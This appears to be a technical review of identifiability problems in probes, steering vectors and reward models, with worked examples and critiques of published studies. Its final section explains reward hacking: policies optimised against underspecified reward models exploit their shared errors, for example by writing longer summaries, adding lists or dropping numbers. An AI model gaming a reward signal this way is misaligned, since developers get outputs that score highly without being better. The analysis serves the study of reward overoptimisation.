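If a parameter's profile is flat everywhere, the other parameters can fully compensate for any change in it. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, found flat profiles for four of the seven unknowns in a model of cell signalling. They take a flat profile to indicate structural non-identifiability, and recommend plotting the other parameters along the profile to see which ones compensate. For a probe with two perfectly correlated coordinates, this plot would show the second weight falling by one whenever the first rises by one.

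Flatness is harder to interpret for large probes. A probe with 2,048 weights fitted to 64 examples will generally have a flat profile for every weight because there are so few examples. A flat profile suggests a structural problem only if it stays flat as the number of texts of the same kind grows.

If the profile rises towards a peak but levels off above the threshold on one side, the data limit the parameter in only one direction. Borisov and Metelkin therefore recommend judging the two sides separately. Because no computer can scan an infinite range, they call a parameter "practically identifiable within the bounds" if its whole interval lies inside the analyst's chosen search range.

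A shallow profile crosses the threshold on both sides, but far from the peak, so the interval is finite but wide. Whether it is narrow enough depends on the use. A sharply curved profile means that the data determine the parameter precisely, assuming the model is right. It doesn't show that the parameter means what the analyst thinks. For example, with enough data, both weights of the earlier probe that mixed truth with tone would have sharply curved profiles.

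Profiles can also jump, as Raue and colleagues saw for two parameters when a different local optimum gave the best fit in remote regions. Jumps are a risk for probes with hidden layers and for reward models, but not for linear logistic probes, whose likelihood has no separate local optima.

### A probe with one weight

Consider a probe with a single weight $w$ and no offset, trained on a negative example at −1 and a positive one at +1. The log-likelihood is

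$$\ell(w) = -2\log(1 + e^{-w}),$$

which is −0.63 at a weight of 1, −0.10 at 3 and −0.01 at 5. It keeps rising towards zero without reaching it, so it has no maximum. Measured from that limit, the usual 95% region contains every weight with a log-likelihood above −1.92, and runs from about −0.48 to infinity. These two examples don't even settle the sign of the weight.

With ten examples at each point, the log-likelihood is ten times as large and the region runs from about 2.3 to infinity. The sign is now settled, but the size is not. One contradictory label changes this:

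| Training examples | Best weight | Profile-likelihood region | Fisher-information interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each point, separable | None | −0.48 to infinity | −12 to 22, if training stops at 5 |
| Ten at each point, separable | None | 2.3 to infinity | −0.4 to 10.4, if training stops at 5 |
| Ten at each point, one label reversed | 2.9 | 1.4 to 5.8 | 0.9 to 5.0 |

The Fisher-information interval is misleading for separable data. In the second row it is finite when it should be infinite, and it includes zero even though the labels are strong evidence against a weight of zero. If training continued until the weight reached 10, the same data would give a wider interval, from −55 to 75.

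Raue and colleagues' definition of practical non-identifiability requires the likelihood to have a unique optimum, so it strictly excludes the separable cases. The problem is still practical if the true weight is finite, because more examples will eventually include contradictory labels.

The threshold of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory and excludes too many weights here. With two examples and a true weight of −0.5, both labels would come out as they did 14% of the time, so the region would miss the true weight 14% of the time instead of 5%. An exact calculation can instead keep every weight that would produce such perfectly separated labels at least 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is then −1.7 for two examples and 1.6 for twenty, so twenty examples are still enough to determine the weight's sign.

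The analyst should profile the likelihood without the regulariser. In the two-example case, subtracting a light penalty of $0.05w^2$ from the log-likelihood creates a peak at 2.1 and a finite region from −0.8 to 6.9, whose upper limit comes entirely from the penalty.

### Profiling the quantity of interest

Profiling every weight of a 4,096-weight probe at 20 grid points each would take about 82,000 refits, but few analysts need an interval for every weight. Wieland and colleagues describe a prediction profile likelihood, which fixes a prediction instead of a parameter and finds the best fit that makes that prediction. For a linear probe, the analyst can fix the score of a new activation at a series of values and refit all the weights each time. With the two perfectly correlated coordinates, the profile is sharply curved for an activation at (1, 1) and flat for one at (1, −1).

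Whether a model passes an identifiability test can depend on which quantity is tested. Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, fitted six parameters to weekly dengue cases from a 2010 outbreak in Taiwan. The data could not separate the mosquito-to-human and human-to-mosquito transmission rates, but they did determine the basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. That number is enough to describe how fast the disease spreads, but predictions about interventions can still be wrong, because an intervention may affect only one of the two rates.

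For a reward model, the natural quantity to test is the reward difference between two responses that nobody compared. The developer can fix this difference at zero, retrain, and see how much worse the model fits the labelled comparisons. If the fit barely worsens, the labels don't determine which response is better. The test is straightforward with a linear layer on frozen features. A fully trainable network can probably reverse many such rankings and still fit the labels almost as well.

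### Checks that scale to thousands of parameters

Most of the cheaper checks refit the model after changing something and compare the results:

| Check | What changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap refits | Which examples appear, and how often | Anything missing from the whole data set |
| Refits on disjoint data | All the examples | A bias or confound common to both parts |
| Changed seeds | Starting weights and the order of the data | Every ambiguity, if training always reaches the same optimum |
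| Changed regulariser | The rule for choosing among good fits | Ambiguities that all the regularisers tried resolve in the same way |
| Posterior sampling | Parameter values, weighted by fit and prior | Ambiguities that the prior resolves, and solutions the sampler never reaches |
| Information spectrum | Nothing, since it needs only one fit | Solutions far from the fitted one |

None of these checks can detect that truth and tone always coincide in the training texts. To detect this, the analyst needs texts in which truth and tone do not coincide.

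**Bootstrap refits.** Each bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original data set, drawn with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Any two samples have about 40% of the original examples in common, and this overlap makes refits look more stable than they are. Suppose an analyst estimates a class-mean difference in thousands of dimensions when the two classes don't differ at all. Estimates from disjoint data would have an average cosine similarity near 0, but estimates from two bootstrap samples would have one of about 0.5, because both reproduce the chance pattern in the original sample.

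Separable data can make the bootstrap useless. In the one-weight probe with ten examples at each point, every bootstrap sample contains twenty correctly separated examples and has the same likelihood. With the light penalty, every refit returns a weight of 3.9, so the bootstrap standard error is zero even though the data place no upper limit on the weight. If the data contain matched pairs, the analyst should resample whole pairs, since the two texts in a pair are not independent.

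**Refits on disjoint data.** If the data is split in half and each half is fitted separately, the two fits share no examples, but each has only half as many. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and spread over many dimensions, the cosine between the estimates is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the direction both estimate. A cosine of 0.25 between the estimates therefore suggests that each has a cosine of about 0.5 with that direction, and that an estimate from all the data would reach about 0.63.

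Refitting a logistic probe with different random seeds doesn't test identifiability if the probe has a squared-length penalty, because there is then exactly one best fit. If ten seeds give the same direction, that shows only that the optimiser works. Changing the seed is informative for an unpenalised probe with more dimensions than examples, but only if training starts from random weights. Gradient descent leaves the null-space component of those weights unchanged, so that component differs between seeds.

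Seeds matter more for models with many local optima. Craig, Gevertz and colleagues (2023), in *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials*, recommend repeating such fits from many random starting points, since a local search may stop at a poor solution. As with refits to simulated data, the analyst should compare the training losses to tell whether the fits disagree because the data are insufficient or because the optimiser got stuck. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network can also agree because of what they inherited from it, so agreement across an ensemble of them is weaker evidence of identifiability.

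**Changed regulariser.** Changing only the strength of a penalty may not reveal that the weights are unidentified. A squared-length penalty of any strength gives equal weights to two perfectly correlated coordinates on the same scale. If the first coordinate is multiplied by ten before fitting, a light penalty instead gives weights of about 0.99 and 0.01 in the original units. Rescaling coordinates, or penalising absolute values instead of squares, is therefore a stronger test than trying several strengths of one penalty.

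Posterior sampling draws many parameter values in proportion to how well they fit the data and how plausible they are under the prior. Along a direction that the data don't constrain, the posterior is as wide as the prior, so comparing the two widths can reveal such directions. In the one-weight probe with twenty examples, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 puts the upper end of the 95% interval near 24. Raising the standard deviation to 100 moves the upper end to about 225.

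Colebank and Chesler (2022), in *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, treat long tails in the posterior as a warning sign. Wieland and colleagues point out that samplers explore non-identifiable models poorly, and that an informative prior improves the sampling but hides the non-identifiability. They also cite a model of cell invasion for which sampling took about ten times as long as profiling.

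**Information spectra.** The analyst can also compute the Fisher information matrix at the fitted weights and look for eigenvalues near zero. For a probe with 2,048 weights, this takes a single decomposition. The analyst must leave the regulariser out of the matrix, because a squared-length penalty raises every eigenvalue and hides the ones near zero.

The spectrum describes only the curvature near the fitted weights. It can't reveal a second solution elsewhere, such as the one with all rewards and annotator trust values reversed. For separable data, it also depends on when training stopped. In the one-weight probe, the twenty examples carry information of 0.13 if training stops at a weight of 5, but only 0.0009 if it stops at a weight of 10.

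### Cosines and recovery scores need baselines

A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.022, so a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, even though the directions are 84 degrees apart. But if nearly all the variation in the activations is spread equally over ten directions, and the fitted probes lie in that subspace, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and a cosine of 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance. The analyst can measure this baseline by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including any bootstrap.

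A cosine also doesn't show whether two probes behave alike. In the earlier null-space example, two probes had a cosine of 0.10 but gave identical scores on every training text. In networks with extreme activations, two probes with a cosine near 1 can give very different scores. If one coordinate reaches 8,000, a difference of 0.01 in its weight changes the score by 80. So it helps to compare the probes' labels on the intended texts too, again with a baseline, because two probes that are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no label and make independent errors will agree on 82% of texts.

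Similar problems affect the scores that researchers use to test whether a learned representation has recovered known underlying factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined three common scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one learned feature and averages the correlations. $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression on all the features predicts the factors. DCI disentanglement measures whether each feature helps to predict only one factor. MCC was the most popular, appearing in 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed.

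They built artificial representations with known properties, so that any wrong score came from the metric and not from training. Pure noise got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many features as examples. MCC also approached 1 for features that mixed several factors when those factors were strongly correlated. For example, a feature that adds two factors in equal parts has a correlation of 0.71 with each if they are independent, but 0.97 if the correlation between them is 0.9. MCC also stayed at 1 when the representation dropped all but one of the factors, because it scores only the matched ones.

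The other metrics failed in different ways. For a representation that mixed all the factors, adding features alone raised DCI disentanglement from about 0.42 to 0.80. $R^2$ was robust to noise and to correlated factors, but by design it can't distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

The figure of 0.83 does not apply directly to large networks. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the score for noise grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$ for $m$ features and $n$ examples, which is only about 0.18 for 4,096 features and 500 examples. With 100 examples it is about 0.4, so an analyst who searches 4,096 unrelated neurons for the one that best tracks a label should expect a correlation of that size by chance. They recommend reporting each metric's score for a random representation of the same size, computed on the same number of examples. They tested constructed representations,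 not trained ones, so we still don't know how often these failures mislead people in practice.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because their results can make later ones unnecessary:

1. Confirm that training has converged, and test whether the data are separable. If they are, ignore standard errors based on the Fisher information.
2. Compute the information spectrum without the regulariser, and check whether the quantity of interest depends on directions with eigenvalues near zero.
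3. Refit with rescaled coordinates and a different type of penalty.
4. Refit on disjoint halves and compare both directions and predictions with a shuffled-label baseline. If the halves are too small, use the bootstrap with the same baseline.
5. For models with several local optima, change the seed and compare losses as well as predictions.
6. Profile the one or two quantities on which the conclusion depends.
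7. Test the model on examples in which the intended property and its most plausible rival disagree.

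## What a non-identifiable probe looks like

A probe can classify held-out texts almost perfectly even when its training data don't determine its direction. Its weights will then change with the training sample. It may also disagree with equally accurate probes on texts where properties that always occurred together in training appear separately. Most published measurements are side results in papers on other topics, and the cosine similarities they report depend heavily on how much training data the compared probes shared.

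### Six probes for moral content

Reblitz-Richardson's six moral-content probes, each with 2,048 weights and 64 training examples, have high test accuracy, but each test set contains only 16 texts. Each probe classified every test text correctly at some layer of OLMo-2 1B, and the lowest score at any layer was 87.5%. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 16 texts extends down to 79%, and taking the best of 16 layers makes a perfect score more likely.

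To check whether the probe directions were stable, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs 200 times, refitted the probe each time and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original. The average cosine was between 0.74 and 0.80 in the first three layers and between 0.79 and 0.85 from layer 6 onwards. Reblitz-Richardson treats values above 0.8 as stable and bases the paper's main claims on the later layers.

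Those values are less reassuring than they look because every resample reuses pairs from the original fit. Even if each pair pulled the probe in an unrelated direction, the expected cosine would be about 0.71 for a class-mean difference and about 0.80 for a maximum-margin separator, which gives no extra weight to duplicated examples. Probes trained for 50 epochs probably fall between the two, so a threshold of 0.8 could be close to the cosine expected by chance.

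The test accuracy makes it very unlikely that these directions are due to chance alone, but they could still be far from the directions that unlimited data would give. If the probes behaved like class-mean differences, a bootstrap cosine of 0.74 would imply a cosine of only about 0.4 between the fitted direction and the unlimited-data direction, and 0.82 would imply about 0.7. Both figures would be lower if duplicates counted for less.

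The directions also depend on the method of estimation. Reblitz-Richardson computed the class-mean difference for each category and found average cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 with the probe's weights. Some gap was to be expected, since the two methods estimate different quantities, but the choice between them affects how closely the model seems to relate categories such as care and fairness. At the first layer, directions for different moral categories had an average cosine of 0.22 with one another when measured by probe weights and 0.41 when measured by class means. A third method took the first principal component of the differences within pairs, and its directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.26 with the probe weights. That result is weak evidence about the other two methods, because the component explained just 8 to 11% of the variance and classified texts poorly.

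Changing the texts altered the directions even more. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson estimated a second set of class-mean directions from published moral vignettes, five per category. The cosines between these directions and those from the original sentences ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Low values are unsurprising, because five vignettes are very few and they differ in style from the sentences. But an analyst who had started from the vignettes would have reported quite different directions for the same six categories.

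### Probes that share less data

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) wanted to train the small language model Gemma-3-1B to write less toxic replies, using probes to measure toxicity. They fitted ten probes to the same layer on non-overlapping sets of 500 examples each, with labels from a separate toxicity classifier. The average cosine similarity between two probes was 0.25, with a range of about 0.17 to 0.33.

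Wehner and Fritz attribute the differences partly to training runs that ended in different local minima, but their penalised logistic probes have only one minimum, so the differences must come from the samples. By the square-root rule for independent fits, each probe has a cosine of about 0.5 with the direction they all estimate. Averaging the ten would raise this to about 0.88, so the low cosines mean that 500 examples were too few to find the common direction accurately, not that there is none.

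A probe may be non-identifiable even with more examples than dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied the activations at each step into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. To predict that outcome from the copied activations, they fitted one probe for each task at three layers of each model, 150 in all. At the main layers, the probes ranked the activations from a random successful run above those from a random unsuccessful run 84% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 80% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

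They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between those two was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 in both models for the class-mean difference. A typical task supplied roughly 12,000 training examples for the 4,096 weights of a Llama probe, but many examples came from the same chain of reasoning and so were far from independent.

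Any two of these five fits share three quarters of their training data, so their cosines are not comparable with those of the toxicity probes. If each example adds its own independent error to the estimate, an analyst can convert all the figures to a common scale:

| Directions | Data in common | Reported cosine | Rough cosine with no data in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content, probe weights | The whole resample | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.2 to 0.6, or less |
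| Task-solving, probe weights | Three quarters | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Task-solving, class-mean difference | Three quarters | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity, probe weights | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights of all these probes look similarly unstable once the overlap is removed, even though the reported cosines range from 0.25 to 0.85. The conversion is crude, and the task-solving figures slightly understate similarity because they come from the least similar pair.

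The task-solving weights also pointed in quite a different direction from the class-mean difference. Their median cosine with the activation pattern, which was almost identical to the class-mean difference, was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Weights that also cancel noise can differ in this way without being wrong, but they are a poor guide to how successful states differ from unsuccessful ones.

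### What the moral probes do show

These figures bear on the moral-content study's main claim, that a language model represents the six moral categories as distinct but related directions. The evidence that they are related is fairly good. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, much higher than that of the non-moral comparison concepts, which were fitted to samples of the same size. Random errors can't explain this difference, because they push the cosine between separately fitted directions towards zero. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages was 0.20 to 0.24.

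That result still depends on how the neutral texts were chosen. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own match, the average cosine rose to 0.53 because all the probes had learned to recognise the same neutral sentences. The matched design avoids this problem, but the part the probes share may still be emotional tone.

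The cosine of 0.26 is much weaker evidence that the categories are distinct. Wehner and Fritz got 0.25 from ten probes for a single property. If all six moral probes had the same ideal direction, and each had a cosine of 0.5 with it, their average cosine with each other would be 0.25. The study also rules out a single moral direction on the grounds that the six directions span five dimensions after centring, but six noisy estimates of one direction would do the same. A better test would compare the cosine between two care probes, fitted to separate halves of the data, with the cosine between a care probe and a fairness probe fitted to equally small samples.

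Better evidence for distinct categories comes from the study's 300 moral dilemmas, which each set two categories against each other. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a probe to each of the 15 pairs of categories and measured how much of the probe's squared length lay in the plane of the directions for those two categories. The average over layers was 9.1%, compared with 3.9% for planes of categories that the dilemma did not involve. Errors in the category directions would not favour the matching categories, so the directions must contain something specific to each category. That could be vocabulary, since a story about a nurse's disobedience probably shares words with sentences about care and authority.

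### Good accuracy with unrelated directions

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found directions that barely agreed at all. They studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one fast and one slow. They trained linear probes to read properties of each cell in a 30-by-30 maze from these states, and repeated the training with five random seeds. For the slow state, they report:

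| Property of the cell | Accuracy | Average cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100% | 0.79 |
| Free cell | 100% | 0.76 |
| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Passable but off the path | 98.5% | 0.47 |
| Corner on the path | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Near the start | 83.0% | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

Two random directions in this 512-dimensional state have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so the dead-end probes agreed no better than chance. Probes for the same five properties had more stable directions in the fast state, with cosines of 0.22 to 0.81 and accuracies of 86 to 90%.

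Rodrigues and Kang define "near" as within five steps of the start, which covers at most 61 of the 900 cells in a maze. On cells picked at random, a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 93% of the time, so an accuracy of 83% shows that the probe learned something only if the test cells were more evenly balanced. Rodrigues and Kang's main probes for the five properties scored between 84 and 98%, so the refits behind the table may also have fit less well, and some of the instability could come from the training procedure rather than the mazes.

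Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku probes illustrate a different ambiguity. Three probes predicted whether a digit broke the rules for its row, its column or its box. Probes for the same rule but different seeds had a cosine similarity of about 0.71, while probes for different rules had a similarity of about 0.95. The direction depended more on the seed than on the rule, probably because a misplaced digit often breaks several rules at once, so the three sets of labels nearly coincide. Although these probes are about 88% accurate, it would be a mistake to call any one of them the network's direction for row violations.

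### Equal accuracy, different answers on new texts

The task-solving study shows that probes with similar accuracy on familiar data can perform differently on new texts. In Llama, the probes trained on arithmetic tasks scored about 84% on the ranking measure when tested on their own tasks, about the same as the other probes on theirs. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied the arithmetic probes to logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, they scored 55 to 60%, where 50% is chance. Probes trained on those types of task scored 62 to 75% on the same tasks. All the probes had learned to predict whether the copied state would produce a correct answer, but the arithmetic labels alone did not determine which signals of success would carry over to other tasks.

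A probe can also fail on new texts because of its offset. Reblitz-Richardson applied the moral probes, trained on single sentences, to the dilemmas, which are short stories. The authority and loyalty probes classified them little better than chance. Yet in every category, the moral text still scored higher than its neutral match along the probe's direction in more than 95% of pairs. The stories had shifted all the scores, so the cutoff fitted to single sentences was in the wrong place. An analyst who saw only the poor classification could wrongly blame the direction.

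The toxicity probes show that probes with low cosine similarity don't always disagree. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma on toxic comments while penalising activations that one probe scored as toxic. If probes with a cosine of 0.25 relied on different signals, the model could have learned to evade that probe without affecting the others. After training, the penalised probe ranked a random toxic reply above a random non-toxic one 94% of the time, and two probes not used in training did so 95% of the time. Much of the difference between their weights apparently lay along directions that hardly affected these scores. This was one training run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy.

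### Steering vectors

If adding a steering vector $v$ to the activations makes a model more polite, it is tempting to call $v$ the politeness direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't single out such a vector. For small changes,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $o$ is the list of scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect at every strength for which the approximation holds.

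This is correct if such a $v_0$ exists, but nothing guarantees that it does. The model scores many more tokens than its activation has coordinates, so $J$ could respond to every direction. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ has to be in its null space for all of them. As evidence of a large null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, but 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions in any model. A direction along which activations rarely move may also have a large effect on the output when they are pushed along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath partly acknowledge this when they say they have not shown that the two null spaces coincide.

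Their main experiment tests the idea by comparing steered outputs. For five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed $v$ as the mean difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then generated text for 100 new prompts, once steering with $v$ and once with $v$ plus a random unit vector orthogonal to it, and scored the trait with automatic classifiers. They measured the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average scores in units of their standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen2.5-3B.

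A small $d$ here is weak evidence for a null space. The added vector has length one, whereas the length of $v$ depends on the difference in activations. If $v$ had length 10, the perturbed vector would point less than 6 degrees away from it, and we would expect similar behaviour. Adding a short random vector may also have little effect on any model, steered or not. In a later test on prompts like those used to compute $v$, $d$ also reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

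A further experiment uses orthogonal vectors as long as $v$ itself, and its results count against the claim that such vectors are inert. It measures how far the next-token scores move:

| Model and trait | Steering with $v$ | Adding an equally long orthogonal vector to $v$ | Replacing $v$ with an equally long random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
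| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |

A vector in the null space would not move the scores. Adding the orthogonal vector moved them 85 to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, depending on the trait, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

Orthogonal vectors seem to disturb the model as much as any others. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that they disturb it less than random vectors do, stressing that the third column of numbers is always larger than the second. But in thousands of dimensions a random vector is itself almost orthogonal to $v$. The third number is larger because replacing $v$ also removes the effect of $v$. If the two effects are unrelated, the third number should be the square root of the sum of the squares of the first two. For formality in Llama, this predicts 135.4, and the measured value is 136.6. The prediction is within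 15% for all ten combinations of model and trait.

The remaining comparison is between $v$ and the first principal component of the activations, a vector found by a different method. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but $d$ never exceeded about 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath read this as two very different vectors producing the same behaviour. Both vectors might instead have little effect. Suppose steering with $v$ raises the average formality score by 0.02, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $d$ between steering with $v$ and not steering is 0.1, and any vector that does nothing would count as equivalent to $v$. The case they find most striking, sentiment in Llama, had a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19. If $v$ made text clearly more positive, one would expect a vector pointing largely the other way to make it more negative, or at least not equally positive.

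A convincing test would therefore need to show that $v$ has a large effect compared with no steering, and that a vector of the same length but at a large angle to $v$ has the same effect. Adding the orthogonal vector by itself would show whether it is inert. The null-space argument is a good reason not to assume that a steering vector is unique, but the experiments already reported don't establish how many equivalent vectors there are.

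### Claims that survive an unstable direction

An unstable probe can still show that a property is decodable, meaning that a linear function of the activations predicts it. Showing this requires only good performance on new examples and a fair baseline, and Mehrafarin and Konstas provide both. Copied states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 28 percentage points in Llama and 26 in Qwen, so the activations must contain information about success beyond their position. This conclusion holds even though the weights changed from fit to fit.

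The analyst can also keep using the probe on texts of the same kind, and can report quantities that stayed stable when the weights changed, such as the class-mean difference in the task-solving study. But a stable direction may not control the behaviour. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question from its successful and unsuccessful states. Rotating Llama's activation towards that direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged these directions over a task and used the average for every question, accuracy stayed at 46%.

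A non-identifiable probe does not support the claim that its direction *is* the concept, because another sample would have given a different direction. No measurement of the original direction can fix this. Claims that depend on that direction being the concept are also unsupported, such as the claim that care and fairness lie 75 degrees apart in the model (a cosine of 0.26).

Experiments that remove a direction are especially easy to misread. If two toxicity probes have a cosine of 0.25, deleting the first probe's direction from the activations leaves 97% of the length of the second's, so toxicity may remain easy to decode and available to the model. Rodrigues and Kang found that deleting probe directions from their puzzle-solving network did about as much damage as deleting random ones. This supports their conclusion that the network does not depend on those directions, but it may still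 use the properties through directions the probes missed. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting one category's direction in OLMo-2 7B affected text about that category more than text about the others, but did not delete random directions for comparison. Even with that control, the result would show only that the deleted direction overlaps with something the model uses, and a noisy estimate can do that while pointing mostly elsewhere.

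## How undetermined reward models lead to wrong conclusions

Unlike an undetermined probe direction, which misleads the people who interpret it, an undetermined reward model can do damage before anyone interprets it, because developers select or train language models to get high scores from it. The problem arises from underspecification, where training yields models that are equally good on familiar data but differ on new kinds of data. Optimising against a reward model tends to produce such new data.

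### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a developer's preference data contain only ordinary responses, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward model scores these perfectly. A tenth of the language model's responses are unlike anything in the data. They are all poor, with a true quality of −1, but the data barely constrain their scores, which vary around −1 with a standard deviation of 3. The developer generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score:

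| Responses per prompt | Chance that the developer keeps an unusual one | Average score of the kept response | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 16 | 26% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.9 | −0.7 |

Accuracy on held-out pairs of ordinary responses is 100% in every row. With 16 responses, the developer mostly selects good ordinary ones. With 256, about 26 are unusual, and one of them nearly always has a very high score by luck, so the developer would do better to pick at random. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can make responses common that were rare or absent in the preference data, as Liu and colleagues point out.

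### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated underspecification with real preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

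The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Their mean accuracy ranged from 66% to 91% depending on the task and size, with a standard deviation among the 25 of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

Their choices differed much more. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, at every size. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common, and some disagreements were probably between responses of similar quality. But reward models with other pretraining seeds scored each model's chosen response clearly lower than that model did, as we would expect if each model partly selects for its own errors. The free constant for each prompt can't explain the different choices, since it doesn't affect the ranking within a prompt.

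The gap in scores persisted in the larger models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one of the reward models for reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the reward models' rankings of the new summaries agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak.

### What ensembles fix

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. On the Reddit task, they used the largest reward models to select summaries, and a still larger T5 reward model to compare the selected summaries with summaries from the original language model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining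 seed.

The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, therefore served as a second judge. The ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 judge had.

Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% did for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extrapolated from this in the same direction, so training produced summaries much longer than those labellers had typically preferred. When the reward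 was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They selected the best of up to 12,500 responses and found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalised disagreement. Averaging the scores still failed when they made a quarter of the training labels wrong. However, a single 7-billion-parameter reward model provided both the training labels and the final evaluation scores. If it shared the smaller models' bias towards lists or long responses, the experiment would have counted that bias as true quality. The experiment therefore tested whether ensembles remove individual models' errors, but it could not detect errors shared by all the reward models, including the one used for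 evaluation.

A learned reward can also look correct because the agent trained alongside it behaves well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze such rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. In a small world with two rooms, the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the data included little from the outer room, and the reward network wrongly gave some places in it high scores. Some new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks solved this problem by lowering those scores. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer improved its behaviour but made the learned reward worse for new agents, probably because the data then contained too little bad behaviour.

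### Ten heads on one frozen model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten linear reward heads on the same preference data and frozen Gemma-2B features. The ten scores for a typical response had a variance above 3. The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so their scores differed by more than a constant offset.

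Variance in score differences across reward heads doesn't prove that the heads would prefer different responses. If one head's scores were twice another's, the differences would vary too, but both heads would rank all responses identically. The reported variances do not rule this out. A better measure would be how often two heads prefer different responses.

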